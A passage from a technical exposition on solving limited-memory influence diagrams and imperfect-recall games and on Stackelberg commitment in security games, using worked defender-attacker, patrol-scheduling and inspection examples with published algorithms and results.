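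The model as a whole has a Nash equilibrium if it is finite and the players have perfect recall. Foxabbott and colleagues consider this equilibrium unrealistic because each player must best respond to the others' rules even if those rules make no sense to that player. In the example, the human gives no probability to the game that exists only in the system's beliefs, so the equilibrium allows the human to act at random in it.

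One proposed alternative is a recursive best response. Each player's beliefs about the others stop at a finite depth. At the deepest level, the other players follow fixed rules. The analyst finds the best response to those rules, inserts it as a fixed rule one level up, and repeats this until reaching the real game.

This procedure applies to the earlier case of an attacker that has a known gain of 200 and is unaware of the response. The attacker's diagram omits the response, so its best rule in that diagram is to attack only soft assets. With that rule fixed in the defender's diagram, the defender should harden the asset. The defender would gain 100 by revealing the response, provided the attacker believed it.

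## Defenders who forget or cannot share information

Many defenders are organisations whose members do not know everything their colleagues have seen and done, so perfect recall is harder to assume for them than for one person facing one attack. For example, a night shift may not know what the day shift decided, and a monitoring system may delete its records after a week.

### Diagrams with limited memory

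A limited-memory influence diagram drops the assumption of perfect recall. At each decision node, the decision-maker knows only the values of the node's parents. Lauritzen and Nilsson, who introduced the name, do not require the decisions to follow a single order in time, so several people can decide at once.

Detwarasiti and Shachter treat a team as one person with imperfect recall. Its members agree on aims and probabilities but cannot share everything they know, often because they commit to actions in parallel or because full records would be impractical. Sometimes an organisation limits information deliberately because it wants some members to follow simple rules. An analyst can then delete an information arc to shorten a guard's instructions, and compare the expected utilities with and without the arc to see how much is lost.

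*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defines recall as imperfect when a player loses information it once held, so a defender that cannot see the attacker's move may still have perfect recall.

### Two shifts that cannot see each other

In the earlier example of two shifts guarding two servers, the late shift could see where the early shift had gone. Without that information arc, the late shift must make the same choice wherever the early shift went.

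| | Late shift on server 1 | Late shift on server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early shift on server 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Early shift on server 2 | 0 | 6 |

The plan "both on server 2" is worth 6 and falls to 0 if either shift moves alone, so it is a local maximum strategy. The analyst can no longer correct the late shift's rule for a situation the plan never reaches, because the late shift has no such rule. The plan therefore improves only if both shifts move to server 1 together.

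Backward induction cannot start here because each shift's best choice depends on the other's rule. For example, if the early shift guards server 1 with probability p, the late shift expects 10p from guarding server 1 and 6(1 − p) from guarding server 2, so server 1 is better only if p is above 0.375. This mutual dependence creates a cycle in the relevance graph, even though there is only one player.

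The best plan is worth 10 with or without the arc, but the arc lets the analyst find that plan one decision at a time.

### Improving one rule at a time

Lauritzen and Nilsson's single policy updating works on any limited-memory diagram.

1. Give every decision a starting rule, usually one that picks each option with equal probability.
2. Choose one decision and delete its rule. With all the other rules fixed, calculate the expected utility of each option in every situation the decision may face, and adopt the best option in each.
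3. Do the same for the other decisions in turn. One pass through all of them is a cycle.
4. Repeat until a cycle brings no improvement.

An update never lowers the expected utility, because it can keep the old rule. There are finitely many rules that do not randomise, so if every update picks one of these, the procedure stops after a finite number of cycles. The resulting strategy is a local maximum and may not be the best one.

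Each update needs only a probability calculation with the other rules fixed. The analyst can therefore eliminate variables in any order, which often keeps the clusters in the junction tree small.

Lauritzen and Nilsson test the procedure on the problem of a pig breeder, who sells a pig after four months for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it has a disease. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig and the breeder can pay 100 for an injection. The test detects 80% of ill pigs and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. The pig is ill in the first month with probability 0.1. From one month to the next, an injection lowers a healthy pig's chance of falling ill from 0.2 to 0.1 and raises an ill pig's chance of recovering from 0.1 to 0.5. The same diagram could describe a server that an intruder may have silently compromised, with a monthly scan and the option of rebuilding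 it.

The breeder keeps no records of individual pigs, so each decision depends only on the pig's age and the latest test.

| Step | Rule adopted | Expected value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| start | treat at random every month | 644 |
| update month 3 | treat if the test is positive | 667 |
| update month 2 | treat if the test is positive | 690 |
| update month 1 | never treat | 727 |

Another cycle changes nothing, and 727 kroner per pig is the highest value among the 64 plans without randomisation. A breeder with full records could get 729 by treating in month 2 only after two positive tests, and in month 3 if the latest test or both earlier ones were positive, so the records are worth only 2 kroner per pig. Treating after every positive test gives 718, partly because only about 47% of the pigs that test positive in month 1 are ill.

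A random start does not always work so well. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2012) gives an example in which a fire station has three units, each with its own decision node. Sending a unit costs 1, and the operation earns 3.5 if all three go and nothing otherwise, so sending all three is worth 0.5. If every unit starts by tossing a coin, the first one to update has a 1/4 chance that both others go. Going is then worth 3.5/4 − 1 = −0.125, so it stays. The others now have no chance of success and stay too, and the procedure stops at 0. Changing any two units' decisions together would also make this plan worse.

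### Extremal decisions and soluble diagrams

Some limited-memory diagrams can be solved exactly by taking their decisions in the right order. Lauritzen and Nilsson call a decision *extremal* if, given that decision and what is known when it is made, the utilities downstream of it are d-separated from all the other decisions and from everything known at them. Nothing else about the other decisions is then relevant to the utilities that this one can affect.

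Suppose one team decides whether to harden the asset in the running example, and another team responds without knowing the first team's choice. The attack is a chance event whose probability does not depend on hardening, and the breach alone determines the loss. If the response team sees the breach, then Respond is extremal, and responding to a breach is best whether or not the asset was hardened.

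If the team instead sees the attack before it succeeds or fails, the path Harden → Success → Loss is open and Respond is not extremal, because a response is worth its cost only when the asset is soft. With an attack probability of 0.9, the plan "harden and never respond" is worth −136. Changing either team's rule alone lowers that value, but changing both, so that the asset is left soft and attacks are responded to, raises it to −99.

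To look for a solving order, the analyst needs only the arrows:

1. Look for an extremal decision among those that remain.
2. If there is one, delete any information arcs into it that cannot help, turn it into a chance node and return to step 1.
3. If there is none, delete the unhelpful arcs into all the remaining decisions. If this removes any arcs, return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

A diagram is *soluble* if the analyst can repeatedly find an extremal decision and turn it into a chance node until no decisions remain. Deleting arcs sometimes makes an insoluble diagram soluble. To solve a soluble diagram, the analyst starts with a random rule for every decision, then calculates new rules in the order in which the decisions became chance nodes. One cycle of this single policy updating gives the best plan.

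This works because an extremal decision has a rule that is best whatever the other rules are. To prove it, let k be what is known at an extremal decision, d the option chosen there and U the total downstream utility. Let δ be any set of rules for the other decisions. The choice of d changes neither the probability of k nor the utilities that are not downstream, so the best option in situation k is the one with the highest expected value of U.

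Let z stand for the values of all the other decisions and of everything known at them, apart from what k already includes. Averaging over z gives

E_δ[U | k, d] = Σ_z P_δ(z | k, d) × E[U | z, k, d]

The last factor does not depend on δ. Since z and k fix every other decision and everything known at it, the rules contribute only constant factors, which cancel. The factor is also the same for every possible z because the decision is extremal, so we can write it as g(k, d). The probabilities of z add up to 1, so the whole sum equals g(k, d), and the option that maximises g(k, d) is best in situation k, whatever δ is. The analyst can calculate g by making all the other decisions at random, which gives every possible z some probability.

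With this rule fixed, the decision becomes a chance event, and the same argument applies to the next decision. The final plan is at least as good as any other, because replacing another plan's rules with those of the final plan, one at a time in the solving order, never lowers the expected utility.

Every diagram with perfect recall is soluble, so ordinary backward induction is a special case of solving soluble diagrams. An extremal decision relies on no other decision, so a soluble diagram always has an acyclic relevance graph.

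The reverse does not hold. Suppose two guards at separate sites each receive a different intelligence report. Both reports bear on the danger at both sites, but neither guard's action affects the other site. Neither decision relies on the other, so the relevance graph has no arrows. Yet neither decision is extremal, because the other guard's report bears on the loss. The analyst can still solve the decisions in either order, so the relevance graph is the better test of whether a solving order exists.

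### When there is no solving order

Mauá and colleagues prove that finding the best plan without a solving order is NP-hard, even for loop-free diagrams with at most three variables per cluster and three values per variable. They encode the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each decision puts one number in a group, and the expected utility reaches a certain level only if an equal split exists. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value when variables may have many values. A fast method with such a guarantee exists if the clusters are small and each variable has few values.

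One response is to bound how far a plan could fall short of the best one. In the pig problem, Lauritzen and Nilsson let the breeder also see the previous month's test result, treatment and true state of health at each decision. The new diagram is soluble, and its best plan is worth 732. Extra information cannot hurt a single decision-maker, so the breeder knows, without checking all 64 plans, that a plan worth 727 is at most 5 short of the best possible value.

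Branch and bound uses such upper limits to search for an exact solution. It fixes some choices, calculates an upper limit on what any plan that includes them could achieve, and abandons them if a plan already found does at least as well as that limit. *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (Khaled, Hansen and Yuan, 2013) searches through possible histories and merges those that the decision-maker cannot tell apart. This method solved a robot-navigation problem with ten stages and about 10¹⁵⁶ strategies in 50 minutes.

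Their proof that the search finds the best plan assumes that merged histories have the same value, which is not always true. Suppose the early shift has a clue about which server will be attacked, and the late shift sees only where the early shift went. Two histories in which the early shift guarded server 1 but had opposite clues look the same to the late shift, yet guarding server 1 is right in only one of them. The reported running times are therefore more reliable than the claim of optimality.

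Multiple policy updating, the exact method of Mauá and colleagues, eliminates one variable at a time, as the methods for perfect recall do, but keeps several partial plans instead of one. It drops a partial plan only if another does at least as well in every remaining situation. For the fire units, it proceeds as follows:

- **Unit 1.** Going is worth 2.5 if both other units go and −1 otherwise. Staying is worth 0. Neither is always better, so the method keeps both.
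- **Unit 2.** If both units go, the result is 1.5 if unit 3 goes and −2 if it stays. If both stay, the result is 0. If only one goes, the result is −1 whatever unit 3 does, so the method drops those two plans.
- **Unit 3.** The best completion is for all three to go, which is worth 0.5.

In the worst case, the method can discard almost nothing and takes exponential time. But on random diagrams with up to 150 variables, it found exact solutions among as many as 10⁶⁴ strategies.

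A third approach is to hand the problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Decision Programming translates the diagram into a mixed-integer linear programme, a problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. There is a yes-or-no variable for each entry of each decision rule and another variable for each complete course of events. The programme maximises the sum of probability times utility over the active courses of events, and a course is active only if the rules pick all its decisions. For the two shifts, this amounts to

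maximise 10x₁ + 6x₂, where x₁ ≤ e₁, x₁ ≤ l₁, x₂ ≤ e₂, x₂ ≤ l₂, e₁ + e₂ = 1 and l₁ + l₂ = 1

Here e₁ is 1 if the early shift guards server 1, l₁ is 1 if the late shift does, and x₁ is 1 if both do. The variables with subscript 2 are defined the same way for server 2. The optimiser chooses both rules together, so it finds 10 and cannot get stuck at 6.

The drawback is that the number of courses of events grows exponentially with the number of nodes. *Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics* (Hankimaa, Herrala and colleagues, 2023) made the formulas more efficient and added a quick approximate method that gives the optimiser a good starting plan. An alternative formulation based on junction trees works well for problems that repeat the same pattern, such as the pig problem, but poorly when the clusters are large.

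*An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) uses one variable for each group of courses of events that look the same to the decision-makers. It compares the three formulations on 50 random versions of a turbine-maintenance problem with nine uncertain quantities and two decisions, with a one-hour limit for each version.

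| Values per uncertain quantity | New formulation | Junction-tree formulation | Decision Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 3 | 2.6 seconds | 42 seconds | none solved |
| 4 | 49 seconds | 758 seconds, 10 of 50 solved | none solved |
| 6 | 1,111 seconds | none solved | none solved |

The new formulation still grows exponentially. In an oil-drilling problem it handled seven optional tests but ran out of memory at eight.

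These programmes can also minimise the average loss in the worst cases or put a limit on risk, whereas ordinary backward induction fails for both goals. But they find only rules that don't involve randomising, so they would miss the best rule in the earlier example with a limit on the chance of a successful attack. Terho and colleagues also warn that analysts should not delete an information arc just because it doesn't help maximise expected utility, since it may help with these other goals.

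*Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) allows randomised rules and uses the fact that expected utility is a polynomial in the probabilities. For example, if the two shifts guard server 1 with probabilities p and q, expected utility is 10pq + 6(1 − p)(1 − q). The method solves a series of convex problems that give increasingly tight upper limits on the best expected utility.

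An analyst using standard software should check which method it applies. According to Terho and colleagues, the default method in GeNIe assumes perfect recall. The default in Hugin stops at a plan that no single change improves, which for the two shifts could be the plan worth 6.

### Forgetful players in a game

With an adversary, imperfect recall can leave a game with no equilibrium in which each decision randomises independently. Fox and colleagues prove this in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* with a coin-matching game that applies directly to the two-gate example. Suppose the defender has two squads that cannot communicate, and the attacker tries one gate without seeing where the squads are. The defender stops the attack only if both squads are at that gate.

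Let the squads independently go to the north gate with probabilities p and q. They stop an attack there with probability pq, and an attack on the south gate with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Suppose there is an equilibrium. If one gate were easier to attack, the attacker would always choose it, the defender would send both squads there, and the attacker would switch. The two probabilities must therefore be equal, so p + q = 1 and the defender stops the attack with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. But the defender could stop at least half of the attacks by sending both squads to whichever gate the attacker is more likely to choose, so no equilibrium exists.

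If the defender tosses one coin in advance and gives both squads the same sealed orders, the squads stop half the attacks whichever gate the attacker chooses, and neither side can do better. Without shared orders, the defender can guarantee stopping only 1/4 of attacks. The squads don't need to communicate during the attack. This plan is a mixed strategy, meaning that the player randomises once over complete plans. Every finite MAID has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. To represent the shared orders in the diagram, the analyst adds a node with an arrow to each squad's decision.

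The analyst could instead treat the squads as two players with the same aim. Tossing separate coins would then be an equilibrium, because neither squad can gain by changing its rule alone. The analyst would advise the squads to accept a 1/4 chance of stopping the attack, even though sealed orders would raise it to 1/2.

Sealed orders are practical for squads, but a mixed strategy does not suit every forgetful player. Zheng and colleagues point out that coordinating choices across different situations requires memory. A device that erases its state after every decision could not follow a coordinated plan unless something else stored it.

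Independent randomisation is enough if no player's own decisions form a cycle in the relevance graph, a condition called *sufficient recall*. This is weaker than perfect recall, which Koller and Milch's theorem assumes. The two squads lack sufficient recall because each squad's best choice depends on the other's rule.

A player may also be *absent-minded*, unable to tell whether it has already made a decision and so forced to use the same rule each time. The standard example is a driver who passes two identical exits. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4 and driving on is worth 1. A fixed rule gives at most 1, but leaving with probability 1/3 at each exit gives 4/3. Searching only fixed plans can therefore miss the best rule for an absent-minded player, such as a checkpoint program that keeps no record of earlier checks. That search is enough for a player who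 is merely forgetful, because randomising then never beats the best fixed plan against given opponents.

A mediator who recommends moves can also correlate randomisation between players with different aims. Fox and colleagues use a version of the hiring example in which an applicant, hard-working or lazy with equal probability, sends the firm one of two free signals. If the mediator gives each player a complete plan at the start, the firm never hires anyone, and the expected utilities are 0 for the applicant and 6 for the firm. If the mediator waits until the applicant's type is settled, it can tell only a hard-working applicant which signal to send. The signal then works like a password, which a lazy applicant guesses half the time. Two-thirds of those who send the right signal are therefore hard-working, so the firm gains by hiring them, and the expected utilities rise to 3.5 and 6.5.

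Fox and colleagues show that this second kind of equilibrium takes polynomial time to find if the clusters are small and the players have sufficient recall. Without sufficient recall, even deciding whether an equilibrium in independent rules exists is NEXPTIME-hard, so no method can do it in polynomial time for every diagram. The method of Zheng and colleagues either converges to such an equilibrium or certifies that none exists, and for almost all games it finishes in finitely many steps.

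## When a fixed plan does better than the best choice at each step

Under backward induction, the defender chooses its response after an attack. An attacker that can predict this response will exploit it, so the defender may do better through commitment, which means binding itself to a decision rule that the attacker learns before it moves.

### A promise to respond

Suppose the defender in the running example sees the attack and a response costs 90. If a soft asset is attacked, responding gives the defender −170 and not responding gives it −160, so its threat to respond is not credible. Under backward induction, the defender therefore hardens the asset and gets −100.

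Now suppose the defender makes a binding promise to respond to an attack, and the attacker knows this. The attacker expects −20 from attacking a soft asset, so it does not attack, and the defender gets 0 without hardening or responding. The promise works only if the defender would accept a loss of 10 to keep it.

### Committing to a probability

When the defender cannot see the attack and a response costs 30, the defender's equilibrium payoff is −60. If the defender instead announces a response probability and keeps to it, the result for a soft asset depends on that probability as follows.

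| Response probability | Attacker's expected gain from attacking | Attacker's choice | Defender's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | attack | −160 |
| 0.5 | 20 | attack | −135 |
| 0.74 | 0.8 | attack | −123 |
| 0.75 | 0 | either | −22.5 or −122.5 |
| 0.76 | −0.8 | stay away | −22.8 |
| 1 | −20 | stay away | −30 |

The defender does best by committing to respond with probability 0.75, which is also its response probability in equilibrium. This commitment has a value of −22.5. The defender gains because the attacker never attacks, whereas in equilibrium it attacks with probability 0.375.

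At exactly 0.75 the attacker is indifferent, so the figure of −22.5 assumes that it breaks the tie in the defender's favour. The defender does not have to rely on this, because at 0.76 the attacker strictly prefers to stay away, and the extra responses lower the defender's payoff by only 0.3. As von Stengel points out in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the favourable tie-break follows from equilibrium reasoning, because otherwise the defender would have no best rule.

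With the alarm that detects 90% of attacks, the defender commits to responding to 5/6 of alarms and never responding without one. The attacker does not attack, so the only alarms are false ones, which occur in 10% of periods, and the defender's cost is 30 × 0.1 × 5/6 = 2.5. Responding to every alarm costs 3, but the attacker then expects −12 from an attack, so the defender doesn't need to randomise or rely on an indifferent attacker choosing not to attack.

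| Alarm | Value in equilibrium | Value with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| none | −60 | −22.5 |
| 70% detection, 10% false alarms | −81.4 | −7.5 |
| 90% detection, 10% false alarms | −10 | −2.5 |

The 70% alarm hurt the defender in equilibrium but helps when the defender can commit to a rule in advance. A committed defender can always announce a rule that ignores the alarm, and the attacker would then respond as if there were no alarm. Extra information therefore cannot make the best commitment worse for the defender, provided the attacker does not see that information too.

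The power to commit never hurts the defender either, if the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the defender can commit to its equilibrium strategy, and the attacker's reply then leaves the defender at least as well off as in equilibrium. Commitment brings no gain in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it helps in the running example because both sides prefer no attack to an attack that meets a response.

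### Why the attack is no longer an ordinary chance event

In the defender's half of the diagram, Attack is a chance node whose probability may depend on hardening. If the attacker learns the response rule, the probability depends on that rule as well:

EU(δ) = Σ δ₁(h) × P(a | h, δ₂) × δ₂(r | h, a) × ψ_D(h, a, r)

Here h, a and r are the values of Harden, Attack and Respond, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the defender's two rules. The proof that backward induction finds the best plan requires probabilities that do not depend on the defender's rules, but P(a | h, δ₂) depends on δ₂.

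The promise example shows where backward induction goes wrong. At Respond, the method compares −170 for responding with −160 for holding back, given that an attack has happened. The probability of the attack is the same for both choices, so it drops out. But that probability depends on the defender's rule. For a soft asset, the attacker is certain to attack under the rule "hold back", which is worth −160, and does not attack under "respond", which is worth 0.

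Adding an arrow from Respond to Attack would not fix the diagram, because it would create a loop. The arrow would also wrongly show the attacker seeing the response before moving. The attacker moves before the response exists and reacts to the defender's rule for choosing it.

Records of past attacks can mislead for the same reason. A defender that has committed to responding with probability 0.76 will record no attacks. An analyst who therefore sets the probability of attack to 0 will find that not responding saves 22.8 per period. If the defender then stops responding and the attacker finds out, the defender's value falls to −160. Forecasts like those in adversarial risk analysis have the same weakness when the attacker can learn the defender's rule, because they stay fixed while the defender compares rules.

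### Drawing the rule as a decision

An analyst can make backward induction valid again by adding the commitment to the diagram as an early move.

| Node | Owner and kind | Arrows come from | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | defender, decision | none | the possible response rules |
| Harden | defender, decision | Rule | harden or leave |
| Attack | attacker, decision | Rule, Harden | attack or stay away |
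| Respond | chance | Rule, Harden, Attack | whatever the rule prescribes |

The other nodes are unchanged. Respond is now a chance node because the defender no longer chooses at that point. The analyst finds the best attack for each rule and each hardening choice, then the best hardening choice for each rule, and finally the best rule. With a response cost of 90, the defender hardens the asset and gets −100 under "hold back", but leaves it soft and gets 0 under "respond to any attack".

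*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) also represents commitment as a game tree in which the leader chooses first. If the defender can commit to a probability of responding, Rule has infinitely many values, but the analyst does not have to try them all. For each of the attacker's options, the analyst finds the probability that is best for the defender among those that make the option the attacker's best reply. Staying away is a best reply when the probability is at least 0.75, and the defender's best expected payoff in that range is −22.5. Attacking is a best reply when the probability is at most 0.75, and the best payoff is then −122.5. The analyst keeps the better result, −22.5.

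The drawback of a Rule node is that it needs a value for every possible rule. In Wang and Neil's working-week example, Friday's protection decision has three options in each of 243 situations. Backward induction makes 243 separate choices there, but a Rule node would need 3²⁴³ values, or about 10¹¹⁶, even without randomised rules.

### Graphs with nodes for rules

Hammond and colleagues leave the moves as they are and add a second layer to the diagram. In a *mechanised graph*, each decision node gets an extra parent that stands for its decision rule, and each chance or utility node gets one that stands for its probabilities. Arrows can connect these extra nodes, and one from the response rule to the attack rule means that the attacker takes the response rule into account when choosing the attack rule. These arrows run the opposite way from those in the relevance graphs above, and they may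 form loops. When the defender does not see the attack, arrows run both ways between the two rules.

To represent commitment, the analyst deletes the arrows into the response rule and fixes its value. The arrow from the response rule to the attack rule stays, so the attacker still adapts to it. Deleting the arrows removes the loop, so the analyst can solve for the attack rule under each response rule.

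The graph also distinguishes a change the attacker learns about from one it does not. To represent a secret change, the analyst fixes the value of Respond and leaves the rule nodes alone. Suppose the response costs 90, the asset is soft, and the attacker expects no response. If the defender makes a binding announcement that it will respond from now on, its value rises from −160 to 0. If it makes the same change secretly, the attack still comes and the defender's value falls to −170. Hammond and colleagues stress that what matters is the information the players have when they choose their rules, not the order of events in time.

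Their hiring example works the same way. If a lottery decides who goes to university and the firm knows this, a degree gives no information about who is hard-working. With equal numbers of hard-working and lazy applicants, the firm then does best to offer everyone a job. If the firm did not know about the lottery, it would keep using its old hiring rule.

Causal models usually assume that changing the process behind one variable leaves the processes behind the others unchanged. Hammond and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in games, because players choose their decision rules in response to each other.

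### From market leaders to patrol schedules

In the 1930s, the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied commitment as a problem of market leadership, in which one firm announces how much it will produce and a second firm then chooses its own output. Thomas Schelling argued more broadly in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain power over its opponent by restricting its own later choices.

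Michael Maschler applied the idea to arms-control inspections in 1966. Von Stengel extends Maschler's result to an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods and faces an inspectee who may violate an agreement several times. Suppose there are three periods, one inspection and at most one violation. If a violation escapes inspection, the inspectee gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If it is detected, the inspectee loses 1 and the inspector loses 0.5. The inspectee knows when the inspection has taken place.

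In equilibrium, the inspector plans to use the inspection in the first, second and third periods with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The inspectee sometimes risks a violation before the inspection, and the inspector's expected payoff is −0.8 by von Stengel's formula. If the inspector commits to the same probabilities, the inspectee waits until the inspection is over and violates only if a period remains. A period remains half the time, so the inspector's expected payoff is −0.5. The inspectee's expected payoff is 0.5 in both cases.

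The same logic applies to security patrols, since an attacker may learn the odds of meeting a patrol without knowing where it is today. In the running example without a response, the defender's value is −100 if it hardens visibly. If the defender instead hides its choice but commits to hardening with probability 0.5, the attacker expects 0 from an attack, and the defender's value rises to −50, assuming the attacker breaks the tie by not attacking.

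In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with limited resources commits to a probability of covering each target, and the attacker picks a target after learning these probabilities. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four targets and two guards. The best plan covers the targets with probabilities of about 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.67, and the attacker then expects 0 from every target. The defender gets −0.5 if the attacker chooses the first target and about −4.7 if it chooses the fourth. By moving a tiny amount of coverage from the first target to the others, the defender can make the attacker strictly prefer the first target and get almost −0.5. This is possible here because each guard can cover any target. Limits on schedules can rule it out, as in the earlier example from Guo and colleagues.

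According to Sinha and colleagues, ARMOR has randomised checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles airport since 2007, and IRIS has scheduled US air marshals since 2009. PROTECT plans Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports. PAWS plans anti-poaching patrols and has had extensive trials in Malaysia and Uganda.

### Computing a commitment over several stages

*Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2021) notes that when two players move simultaneously in a single round, the best commitment can be computed in polynomial time, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that no fast method is known. Letchford and Conitzer showed that finding the best commitment is NP-hard in general for games with several stages.

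Ordinary backward induction fails here because it keeps only one outcome for each situation. In the promise example, after an attack on a soft asset, it keeps the outcome worth −160 to the defender and 60 to the attacker. It discards the outcome worth −170 and −20, which the defender needs as a threat. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that keeps a set of payoff pairs at every point in the tree.

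1. At each end point, record the two players' payoffs as a pair.
2. At each decision of the leader (here the defender), combine the pairs from all its options and add the mixtures it can reach by randomising.
3. At each decision of the follower (the attacker), find the lowest payoff to which the leader can hold the follower after each option. Keep a pair only if it gives the follower at least as much as the highest of these figures for the other options.
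4. At the start, choose the pair that is best for the leader, and trace back the rules that lead to it.

In the promise example, the defender can limit the attacker's payoff to −20 after an attack. Staying away gives the attacker 0, so that pair remains after step 3, and the defender gets 0.

In its full form, this method lets the leader send the follower private signals about what to do, which makes the problem easier. Bošanský and colleagues compare several classes of game in which both players see all earlier moves.

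| Game tree | What the leader commits to | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| players take turns, no chance events | randomised rules | polynomial time |
| players take turns, some chance events | randomised rules | NP-hard, but a fast method gets within any chosen margin |
| some simultaneous moves, no chance events | randomised rules | NP-hard |
| any of the above | randomised rules with signals | polynomial time |

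Chance events make the problem hard because the leader has to choose the possible futures in which to leave the follower better off, so that the follower's average payoff is just high enough for it to cooperate. The hardness proof uses the similar problem of packing a knapsack with the most valuable items under a weight limit. In the running example, the uncertain success of the attack does not cause this difficulty, because nobody moves after the attack and the analyst can average over its outcomes.

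Signals can also raise the leader's payoff, from 1 to 1.5 in one example from Bošanský and colleagues. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (2021) cites work that represents strategies as machines with a limited number of states and finds the best commitment in polynomial time if the strategies' complexity is bounded.

### When a commitment fails

**The attacker may not observe the rule.** According to *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016), the Stackelberg approach is appropriate only if the attacker carries out surveillance and can see the defender's past actions. Malware, for example, may attack without surveillance. If the defender promises to respond at a cost of 90 but the attacker has not heard of the promise, the attacker attacks and the defender gets −170. Relying on the promise is better than hardening only if the probability that the attacker knows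 and believes it is above about 41%.

Korzhyk and colleagues have a partial reply. If the attacker hits one target, and any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, the best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy. The defender can then use it without knowing whether the attacker is watching. In their experiments, the best commitment was almost always an equilibrium strategy even without the condition on groups, but often wasn't when the attacker could hit several targets.

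The response probability of 0.75 in the running example has the same property. If the attacker cannot see the rule and plays its equilibrium strategy, the defender gets −60, the same as if it had not tried to commit. Outside such cases, an unseen commitment can leave the leader worse off than not committing. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small game in which commitment raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 2.5. If the follower did not see the commitment and played its equilibrium move, the leader would get only 0.5.

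Many real cases fall between the two extremes. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) develops solution concepts for these cases, where the leader's power to commit depends on how much of its behaviour the follower can observe.

The defender's promise may not be binding. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* states that the model requires an absolute commitment that the leader cannot go back on. Defenders often have a reason to break their promise. After an attack, not responding saves 10. Under the 0.76 rule, skipping responses saves 22.8 per period until attackers notice.

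A defender can sometimes change its own later incentives. It could deposit more than 10 with a third party and agree to forfeit the money if it fails to respond to an attack, which would make responding its best choice. Or it could pay 15 in advance for a contract that lowers the cost of a response from 90 to 75. After an attack it would expect −155 from responding and −160 from holding back, so it would respond. The attacker foresees this and stays away, and the defender's total is −15 instead of −100. If the analyst adds either arrangement to the diagram as an early decision that changes the later utilities, ordinary backward induction gives the right answer.

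Randomised rules are harder to enforce because an outsider cannot tell whether the defender skipped a response by chance or to save money. Von Stengel's inspector uses a roulette wheel or a similar device with a verifiable probability. A simpler rule may be worth a small loss. With the 90% alarm, responding to every alarm costs 0.5 more than the best randomised rule, but an auditor can check it against the alarm log.

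**The best commitment can fail if the model of the attacker is slightly wrong.** If success is worth 210 to the attacker instead of 200, deterring it takes a response probability of about 0.81. A defender that has committed to 0.75 then faces an attack every time and gets −122.5. *Pure or Unstable* proves that this fragility is typical of best commitments that involve randomising. If both players' utilities are drawn at random from continuous distributions, then with probability 1 there is a single best commitment, and if it involves randomising, the follower has another equally good reply that is worse for the leader.

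Moving slightly away from the tie protects the defender from an indifferent attacker, but not from one that makes small mistakes. If the defender responds with probability 0.76, an attacker loses only 0.8 by attacking, and the defender loses about 99. *Pure or Unstable* recommends robust methods in which the leader prepares for the worst of the follower's nearly optimal replies. To guard against an attacker that might give up as much as 8, the defender should respond slightly more than 85% of the time. This raises the defender's loss from 22.5 to about 25.5, which seems a small increase for the protection.

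The defender can also account for its uncertainty by forecasting the attack separately for each rule it might announce. Suppose the attacker's gain is uniform between 100 and 300. The best commitment is to always respond. A quarter of possible attackers still attack, and the defender's value is −50, compared with −60 in equilibrium. The defender's value changes gradually with the rule, because a small change in the rule changes the probability of attack only slightly. If the gain is uniform between 100 and 700, commitment adds nothing because the defender already always responds in equilibrium, and its value is −90 either way.

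*Deployed ARMOR Protection* describes ARMOR as a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to one rule without knowing which of several types of adversary it faces. Korzhyk and colleagues warn that the known algorithms for such games are practical only for small problems. Sinha and colleagues describe models for attackers who do not calculate precisely. In these models, attackers are more likely to choose better options but do not always choose the best one, and analysts estimate the parameters from data.

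Commitment reduces how much the model has to assume the players know. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the defender needs to know the attacker's utilities, but an attacker who has seen the defender's rule does not need to know the defender's utilities. In an equilibrium with hidden moves, the attacker has to work out the rule from those utilities, which is less plausible for a real attacker.
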